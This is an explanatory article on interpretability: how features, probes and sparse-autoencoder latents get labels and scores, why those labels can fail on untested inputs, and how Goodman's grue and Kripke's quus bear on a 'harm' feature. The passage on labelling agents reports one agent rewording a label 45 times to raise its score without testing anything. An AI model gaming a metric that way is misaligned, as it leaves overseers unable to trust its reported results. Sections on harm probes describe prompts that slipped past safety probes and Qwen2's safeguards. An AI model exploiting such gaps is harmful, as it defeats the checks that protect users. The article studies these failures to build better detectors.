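# Why a neural feature can match a human concept on every tested input and differ from it on others

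## Neural features, human labels and the inputs each one covers

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the details of that arithmetic, so no programmer wrote down what the numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, look for patterns in the numbers that correlate with properties a person can name, and give each pattern a short label, such as "harm", "French text" or "true". Engineers use the labelled patterns to detect those properties, and auditors use them as evidence about what a model represents. Both uses assume that the label fits on inputs nobody has checked.

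Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside a language model that switches on for all 200 harmful texts she inspects and for none of 200 harmless ones. She labels it "harm". She hasn't inspected any pesticide safety data sheets, which are harmless but list lethal doses so that farm workers can avoid them. She can't tell from her 400 texts whether the pattern switches on for such a sheet, because a pattern that tracks harm and a pattern that tracks talk of poisons and weapons could have behaved identically on all 400.

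### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that the model passes from one layer to the next.

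A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its output on a given input is one number. It would be convenient if every neuron stood for one property, but many respond to several unrelated ones. Much current work therefore looks for features, meaning properties that the network represents internally, along directions that cut across many neurons at once. The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

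$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly property $j$ is present in the input. The activation vector is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A neuron corresponds to one axis, while a feature can point in any direction. A network can store more features than it has axes by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A feature's activation is its strength on one input, and the feature "fires" when its activation passes some threshold.

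### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who already has a property in mind can train a probe. She collects examples of texts with and without the property, records the model's activations on each, and fits a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The usual choice is linear:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

The classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds an offset $b$. A positive score counts as "yes". Changes in the activations at right angles to the weight vector $w$ don't affect the score.

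A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property in mind. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes how strongly each dictionary item, or latent, is present, and its decoder adds the items back together:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent stays off unless its reading $u_i \cdot h$ is large enough to outweigh the offset $b_i$. In a common version, training adjusts all the parameters to minimise $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$, averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises latents for being on, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few latents.

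In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so a search of individual neurons would have found little that resembled them. Training doesn't assign meanings to latents, so a person or a language model labels them afterwards by reading examples. When a language model does this, it is called auto-interpretation. Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary items "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because researchers still have to establish whether a dictionary item matches one of the network's own features.

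Probes and latents both produce a strength, which is commonly scored against a label using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts form 40,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. If the harmful text scores higher in every pair, the AUROC is 1. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than not.

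A detector's AUROC depends on the test set as well as the detector. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes for four models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions use the same alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program and how to kill a person. On types of XSTest prompt held back from training, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. On OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers that mixes toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the same kind of probe scored between 0.669 and 0.840.

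The AUROC also leaves out the threshold, which a working detector needs. When Tsatsos set a probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probe caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Extension, misses and false alarms

The extension of a concept is the set of all inputs to which it applies. For "harm" that set includes texts nobody has written yet. A feature has an extension too: all the inputs on which it fires. Call the label's extension $L$ and the feature's extension $F$. The divergence between them is the set of inputs that belong to one and not to the other:

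$$(L \setminus F) \cup (F \setminus L)$$

Inputs in $L \setminus F$, where the label applies but the feature does not fire, are misses. Inputs in $F \setminus L$, where the feature fires but the label does not apply, are false alarms. The pesticide sheet is a false alarm if the feature fires on it. The researcher has learned that none of her 400 texts lies in the divergence.

Neither set has a fixed boundary. Raising the threshold shrinks $F$, which removes some false alarms and adds some misses. People disagree about what counts as harm, so every experiment uses someone's working version of $L$. In XSTest, "unsafe" means that a well-calibrated model should refuse the prompt. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation procedure, so Tsatsos limits his conclusions on that benchmark to those labels.

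Misses are harder to find than false alarms. To look for false alarms, a researcher reads texts on which the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues did this at scale by having another model grade about 1,000 such texts for each of four features, and the strongest activations fitted the labels well. To look for misses, a researcher needs texts to which the label applies, chosen without using the feature. Templeton and colleagues reported that they had no rigorous way to look for misses at scale, so they made spot checks. In one, a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. According to the review in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), most later work uses the label to write or select test texts. Any errors in the label then carry over to those texts.

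A low false-alarm rate alone is weak evidence that a feature matches a concept, since a feature that never activates on unfamiliar inputs produces no false alarms on them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a subtler case in image models, where latents accurately detect a concept absent from their training data but cover only part of it.

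### Three meanings of "the distribution"

An input is in-distribution if it is the same kind of input that researchers used to find, train or check a label, and off-distribution otherwise. The phrase "the distribution" is ambiguous, because researchers may use different inputs for each of these steps.

A model's distribution can mean the data it was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) moved away from that data by adding typing errors to benchmark questions. With more errors, the model scored lower and more SAE latents fired on the text, which suggests that some fired spuriously.

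The training distribution can mean the data used to train the probe or the SAE, which is usually far narrower than the language model's own training data. An ordinary English question resembles much of what a large language model was trained on, but it may be unlike any of the examples used to train a probe on 450 prompts.

It can also mean the handful of examples on which a labeller based the words. For the labels in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a vision-language model received the 25 training images that activated each latent most strongly. An older experiment shows how much a label can depend on which examples the labeller sees. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the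 top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A labeller with only the Quora questions would have written "song titles", and every top example would have fitted that label.

A feature can still match its label on inputs outside its SAE's training distribution. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but their Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on pictures of the bridge.

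### Where a mismatch can sit

The "harm" feature could fire on the pesticide sheet for several reasons. The model may have no concept that matches human "harm", and its nearest concept may include any text that names a lethal dose. The model may separate warnings from threats well, while the direction the researcher found responds to vocabulary about poison. Or the direction may track something real and coherent, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request, and "harm" may be the wrong word for it. Each of these would produce the same false alarm but need a different fix.

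**The model's concept differs from the human one.** Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from this premise in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ under careful inspection. Their best evidence is that in 2023 a team including Kim extracted chess concepts that were new to human players from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concept" for a concept that no amount of explanation could translate into human terms.

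Hewitt and colleagues also consider the view that the gap between human and machine concepts closes as models grow. They reply that systems which outperform people will have more concepts that people lack. That reply is stronger for chess strategy than for harm, because models learn the concept of harm largely from human writing. If the mismatch is in the model itself, a better probe cannot fix it. Researchers can train the model further until it makes the human distinction, or, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, coin a new word for the machine's concept so that nobody confuses it with the human one.

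**The model has the concept, but the probe detects something else.** In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from ordinary prompts in seven language models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests absent from training. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as malicious.

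Wang and colleagues tested what the probes were tracking by having a language model replace the dangerous words in malicious prompts with innocent ones while keeping the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting prompts as malicious. When the researchers also rephrased these innocent prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that phrasing was one of the cues.

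When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the same models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the malicious prompts correctly. The models' concept of harm is therefore unlikely to be at fault, at least for requests this blatant. This does not quite prove that the activations the probes read contained the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, since a direct question may trigger computation that the prompt alone does not.

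The remedy is a better readout, obtained by asking the model directly or by training the probe on examples that separate harm from its usual wording. Tsatsos's probes were trained the second way, which partly solved the problem. On XSTest they clearly outperformed the best classifier that used only the words, which scored 0.728. On OR-Bench they still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 0% to 3% of everyday instructions.

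SAEs can fail in the same place. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that a classifier trained directly on the activations for a small image collection reached an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.998. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with one type of SAE and 0.752 with another. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from human labels, but the activations clearly contained the information needed for a near-perfect score.

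A feature can be measured correctly but labeled wrongly. Earlier work had found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and researchers often took it to represent harmfulness as well. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that follows the request, they clustered by whether the model refused.

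Zhao and colleagues then took harmless requests, appended to each one a question about whether it could cause harm, and pushed the model's activations along each direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This case requires no retraining. The refusal direction is still a good detector when labeled "refusal", and the harmfulness direction can detect harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness representation. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had bypassed Qwen2's safeguards, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect harmful content.

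To tell these cases apart, a researcher can search the same model for any readout that gets the disputed inputs right. Finding one, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows that the model's concept is not at fault on those inputs. Failing to find one is less conclusive, since a linear probe can fail on information that a nonlinear readout recovers. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features are stored in a single number. The best linear readout captures half the variance of each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if both are rare.

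Whether a mismatch counts as a bad readout or a bad label depends partly on what the researcher wanted. Wang and colleagues trained their probes to detect harm, so the probes count as failed readouts, even though the label "requests phrased like the malicious training prompts" might fit them well. An SAE latent has no such target, so when its label fails, researchers can always reword it, though the latent may then be of no use to someone who needed a harm detector.

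## How a feature gets its label and its score

Most feature labels come from a three-step procedure. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A person or a language model reads them and writes a short label describing what they have in common. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other inputs, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. People who look up a feature later usually see only the label and perhaps the score.

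### The original pipeline

Researchers used to label neurons by reading the examples themselves, which takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the work by using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model.

They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 some of the excerpts with the highest activations, with each token next to its activation, and asked for a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and had it simulate the neuron, which means guessing the activation on every token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values:

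$$\text{score} = \mathrm{corr}(\hat a_t,\, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the simulated one. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on out-of-distribution text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

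The procedure has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models, lets users search more than 50 million latents and other directions, including by the meaning of their labels.

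*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical current pipeline, which keeps the same basic design. A language model writes a label of 10 to 20 tokens and then has to simulate the feature from that label. The examples now come from across the feature's range of activations, not only from the top.

### How the examples shape the label

The strongest examples for neuron 221 in BERT, described in the previous section, were about song meanings in one dataset and dated events in another. To check how common this "interpretability illusion" was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 25 randomly chosen neurons and collected the ten sentences that most activated each one in each of four datasets. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80%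 of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random draws. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, which they had no reason to think were features. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets of top examples too. So a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a direction stands for a particular concept.

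Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the four datasets occupy separate regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset are often neighbours that share a topic. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in another region and share a different topic.

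Their experiment used the final layer of an older model, but newer findings suggest that the strongest examples can also mislead within a single dataset. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found that a neuron's activations for different concepts often fall into different bands. In Llama-3.2-3B, one neuron's mid-range activations came from news stories about chips and microprocessors, while its higher activations came from stories that mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi. A labeller who read only the higher band would miss the neuron's response to the chip stories.

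Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied labelling in a 2025 research programme called SPAR, report that the clean-looking top examples make up less than 2% of an SAE latent's activations. The remaining, weaker activations are much noisier.

### A perfect score for a wrong label

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed how the scoring step, which is supposed to catch bad labels, can miss them.

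Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five drawn at random. The top five all contain "2000", where the label correctly predicts that the neuron fires. The label makes a wrong prediction only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains it, the chance of drawing at least one such excerpt is

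$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that the test's random excerpts include it is about 0.5%. The label therefore gets a perfect score 199 times out of 200, although the neuron doesn't respond to half of what the label covers. The test would need nearly 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of including "2001" at least once.

The same thing can happen to any label that is too broad, if the extra cases it covers rarely come up. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the labels were overly broad. If such a neuron were labeled just "stop", random excerpts would seldom include the other uses of "stop" needed to show that the label is wrong.

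Huang and colleagues measured how often this kind of problem occurs. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered that text. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the bad and ambiguous ones.

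Huang and colleagues reported a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. They treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, rather than treating the neuron as a detector of the concept. The precision therefore means that the neuron fired on 64% of the sentences its label covers, and the recall means that the label covered half of the text on which the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

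The labels contained real information, since the actual pairs of neurons and labels averaged an F1 score of 0.56, while random pairs scored 0. But among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with GPT-4's original score, so somebody choosing among the best-scoring labels can't use that score to find the most accurate ones. The score may still be informative across all neurons, because the sample contains only scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weaker within such a narrow range.

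The audit also treated any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Weak activations have little effect on a correlation, so a neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and faintly to many other things could have a good correlation but poor recall. Recall is the more relevant number for finding everything that activates the neuron, but the correlation may be more relevant for learning what a strong activation means.

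A score of 0.8 on the original test means that the label matched the neuron's strongest activations and correctly predicted almost no activation on a few random excerpts. It gives little information about rare inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, or about weaker activations with a different cause.

Labels also tend to be more reliable about what the labeller saw directly than about what it inferred. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 17 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. A language model labelled each latent from examples with the relevant amino acids highlighted. All its claims about which amino acids the latents responded to held up, but its claims about the surroundings, such as whether the amino acid binds zinc, held up in 11 of the 16 testable cases.

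### Whether the model uses the labelled concept

A feature can track a concept without affecting how the model uses that concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a feature that predicts sentiment. The feature may also be useful for steering the model's tone, or may encode the model's own estimate of sentiment, but each claim requires a separate test.

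Huang and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2 XL. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers can run this prompt with one neuron set to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't represent the year in a way that affects the output.

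They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of a country. These concepts covered about 80,000 of the labels. Within each group of layers, they swapped the values of a growing share of neurons, choosing the neurons at random, by how well their labels matched the concept, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test inputs.

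On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels for numerical expressions had somewhat more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as the label predicted.

Part of the explanation is that single neurons are a poor unit for this test. In the first layer, it took the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept, which is hundreds of neurons, to account for 80% of the effect. Even an accurate label on one of them would probably have failed the single-neuron test. The result of the comparison with random selection is harder to explain this way, because that comparison used the same numbers of neurons for each method.

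### Labels from a feature's effect on outputs

Labels written from inputs may describe a feature's effect on outputs poorly, so researchers can also write labels from the outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In one, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then took the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. In the other, they turned the feature up while the model processed 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. A language model then wrote a label from the list of tokens.

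In one example, a feature fired mainly on sentences about business competition, and turning it up made the model more likely to write about war. The feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation shows on its own.

The researchers compared the labels with one test on inputs and one on outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. This is an easy test, since a label that is far too broad can pass if just one of its five sentences happens to contain the real trigger. In the output test, a language model read three sets of generated text and had to pick the set produced by turning up the labelled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

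Labels written from top examples generally did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test. Combining the methods usually worked best on both. The team also compared 100 pairs of labels, one from inputs and one from outputs, that had passed both tests. They judged 41% to be similar and 13% to have no clear relation. In the rest, the output label was more abstract or described a different aspect of the same behaviour. Very different labels can therefore pass the same input test.

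Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output labels to find inputs that activate a latent but are missing from the reference dataset. Researchers call a latent "dead" if it never fires on the text they use to collect examples. The team wrote prompts from the tokens that dead latents promote or suppress, and 62% of the dead latents in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream fired on at least one prompt.

Neuronpedia uses some of the same information. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method that gives the labelling model the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. The older method had labelled one feature in Gemma-2 2B "citation numbers". The next token was always the number 8, so the new method labelled the feature "say 8".

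*From Input to Output* (2026) gives each feature three labels, for what activates it, what it makes the model write, and how the two connect. For a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the third label is that cat-related text pushes the model towards affectionate language.

### Broad labels with narrow triggers

Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature fires. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found some sensible-looking labels that failed this test completely.

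GPT-5 labeled one latent in Llama-3.1-8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", based on the latent's top examples. A sentence full of such verbs, about an analyst who checks the figures and signs the report, gave an activation of 0. The method of He et al. produced a label about film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles gave 12.44. The highest activation Neuronpedia had on record for the latent was 2.969. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label could be true of every example it had seen.

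The same thing happened with a latent in Gemma-2 9B that Neuronpedia labelled as coding syntax related to web development. An instruction about buttons in an HTML template gave an activation of 0. A sentence about the library of Dart, a programming language for apps, gave 135.54, above the recorded maximum of 80.589. In both cases, the procedure for collecting top examples had missed the inputs that activate the latent most.

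He and colleagues produced these labels by training a language model on the results of the test. The model wrote several candidate labels for each latent, and a second model wrote texts from each candidate. The researchers recorded the latent's highest activation on those texts, and trained the labelling model to prefer labels whose texts triggered the latent over plausible labels whose texts didn't. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how reliably texts written from a label triggered the latent. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 34%, labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54% and 56%, and labels by the trained model, SAEExplainer, scored 58%. Most of the improvement over the default labels thus came from using a stronger model.

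Testing by generation has the opposite weakness to simulation. If a label covers only some of the inputs that activate a latent, every text written from that label can still activate it, so the label looks perfect. The "Hates" label may be an example. Neither of the two sentences that He and colleagues published for this latent includes "Hates" outside a film title, so they can't show whether the film title matters or the word alone is enough.

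### Several labels, and agents that test them

Many neurons have several triggers, so a single label has to be either vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use language models to split a neuron's behaviour into separate patterns and label each one. They found about five patterns per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the labels in response to their scores raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, but the final correlations were still only 0.39 to 0.66.

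Other researchers use AI agents to propose a label, design tests for it and revise it when it fails. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes 12 prompts on which a feature should fire and 12 similar prompts on which it should not. One feature's label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that the feature fired mainly because of informal French phrasing.

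Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed with up to four revised ones, so a revised label would win up to 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The French example is better evidence that the tests help, because it shows a specific mistake and its correction.

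A newer approach needs no example texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training improves both until the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed SAE latents to the first model, although it had been trained on whole activation vectors. It sometimes produced reasonable labels. They call the experiment "super unscientific", say they don't know why it works, and warn that these models can make things up.

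### When better labels score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automated labels with ones that human experts wrote after careful investigation. They began with 50 labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, for latents in Gemma-2 2B. By their own criteria, 19 failed. Seven did not match the latent's range of triggers, seven described inputs when the latent was about the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

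They then built an agent that could write test sentences and turn latents up or down, and asked interpretability researchers to label the same latents by hand. The scoring had three parts. In detection, a language model used the label to predict which sentences activated the latent. In fuzzing, it judged whether the highlighted tokens in a sentence were the ones that activated it. The third part compared the meaning of the label with that of the examples. On 27 latents, Delphi's labels averaged 83.8%, the agent's 81.6% and the researchers' 67.6%.

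Delphi labeled one latent "The phrase 'so far'", and that label scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think this happens because careful labels include weaker activations and exceptions, and these qualifications lead the scoring model to make mistakes. They judged the human labels better by their own criteria, so the comparison doesn't prove that the human labels were more accurate. But one human label that scored 30.5% on detection, worse than guessing, still made accurate predictions when the researchers tested it by hand.

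The agent had tools for checking a latent's effect on outputs, but rarely used them because the results didn't raise its score. In one run it reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without testing anything new. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

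## Grue and quus: why finite examples leave a concept's reach open

A label that passes even the best of these tests could be wrong about an untested input. Long before large language models existed, two philosophers showed how serious this problem is, one for predictions about the world and the other for the meaning of words.

### Goodman's emeralds

Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book first published in 1955, discussed an invented word, "grue". Choose some future time $t$. A thing that people examine before $t$ is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue:

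$$\text{grue}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{green}(x) & \text{if someone examines } x \text{ before } t \\ \text{blue}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Since $t$ is still in the future, those emeralds are all grue as well. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two hypotheses imply different colours for any emerald first examined after $t$. The grue hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because those examined later would have been blue all along.

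David Hume argued in 1739 that past regularities can't guarantee future ones. Goodman accepted this and asked why people extend some regularities and not others, since regularities can be found anywhere. For example, every word his lecture audience had heard from him so far had come before the lecture's final sentence, but he hoped nobody expected the same of all the words to come.

Chemists once faced much the same problem that grue poses, without the date that makes grue's definition look like a trick. Every sample of xenon they tested failed to react until 23 March 1962, when Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride and got a compound. The earlier failures had fitted "xenon never reacts" and "xenon reacts with something nobody has tried" equally well, because the tests had left out the right reagent.

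### Kripke's addition

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops a related puzzle from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than 57} \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

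If you meant quus, the answer that fits your past usage is 5. You can't refute the sceptic by pointing to your earlier sums, because plus and quus give the same result on all of them. Saying that you always intended to apply the same rule doesn't settle which rule it was. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke's reason: "I gave myself only a finite number of examples instantiating this function."

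Kripke uses addition as his example, but Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem covers every expression in a language. Kripke's problem also goes further than Goodman's. Goodman took for granted that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings and asked which hypothesis the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's puzzle as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about what expressions mean.

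### The same construction for "harm"

Return to the researcher with the "harm" pattern and her 400 texts. Suppose that none of the harmless ones names a lethal dose, and define harm* like this, with 1 meaning that the concept applies:

$$\text{harm}^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ names a lethal dose} \\ \text{harm}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Harm and harm* agree on all 400 texts but disagree on a pesticide safety data sheet. Unlike the definition of grue, the definition of harm* doesn't refer to a date or to what anyone has inspected, and a network could easily learn something like it.

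Harm* is one of many rivals to harm. Suppose that only 20 texts remain untested. A concept can include or exclude each of them, so $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 extensions agree with the label on everything the researcher has checked, and one of these is harm. Half of them, 524,288, include the pesticide sheet. If she tests one more text and the feature behaves as labelled, half of the extensions drop out, but the rest still split evenly on each of the other 19 texts. So if every extension were equally likely, she could learn nothing about the next text from any number of successful tests. Anyone who learns from examples must therefore consider some extensions more likely than others.

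Restricting features to directions in the activations doesn't reduce the count. A linear classifier on $d$ numbers can divide up to $d + 1$ points in every possible way, provided the points have no special alignment. For Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 4,097 points, and the researcher has 420. So unless her points are specially aligned, each of the 1,048,576 extensions belongs to some linear probe that gets all 400 of her examples right.

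The argument against trusting the label can now be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence for the label is a finite set of inputs on which the feature and the label agree.
2. Many extensions agree with the label on those inputs and differ from it elsewhere.
3. The evidence supports the label's extension no more strongly than it supports the others.
4. So agreement on the evidence does not establish that the feature has the label's extension.

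Finite evidence would not matter if a researcher could check every input. Goodman calls a hypothesis "exhausted" when no undetermined cases remain, and a researcher can exhaust a small domain, such as the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of just ten tokens, which is too many to check. This establishes the second premise, so philosophers have mostly replied by disputing the claim that the evidence supports all the fitting extensions equally.

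### Whether anything favours the label

Goodman argued that people's past use of words determines which hypotheses are projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases. He defined a hypothesis as projectible when it has some support, no counterexamples and some untested cases left, and when every conflicting hypothesis that also meets these conditions is "overridden". "All emeralds are green" overrides its grue rival because "green" is better entrenched. People have based many predictions on "green" and none on "grue".

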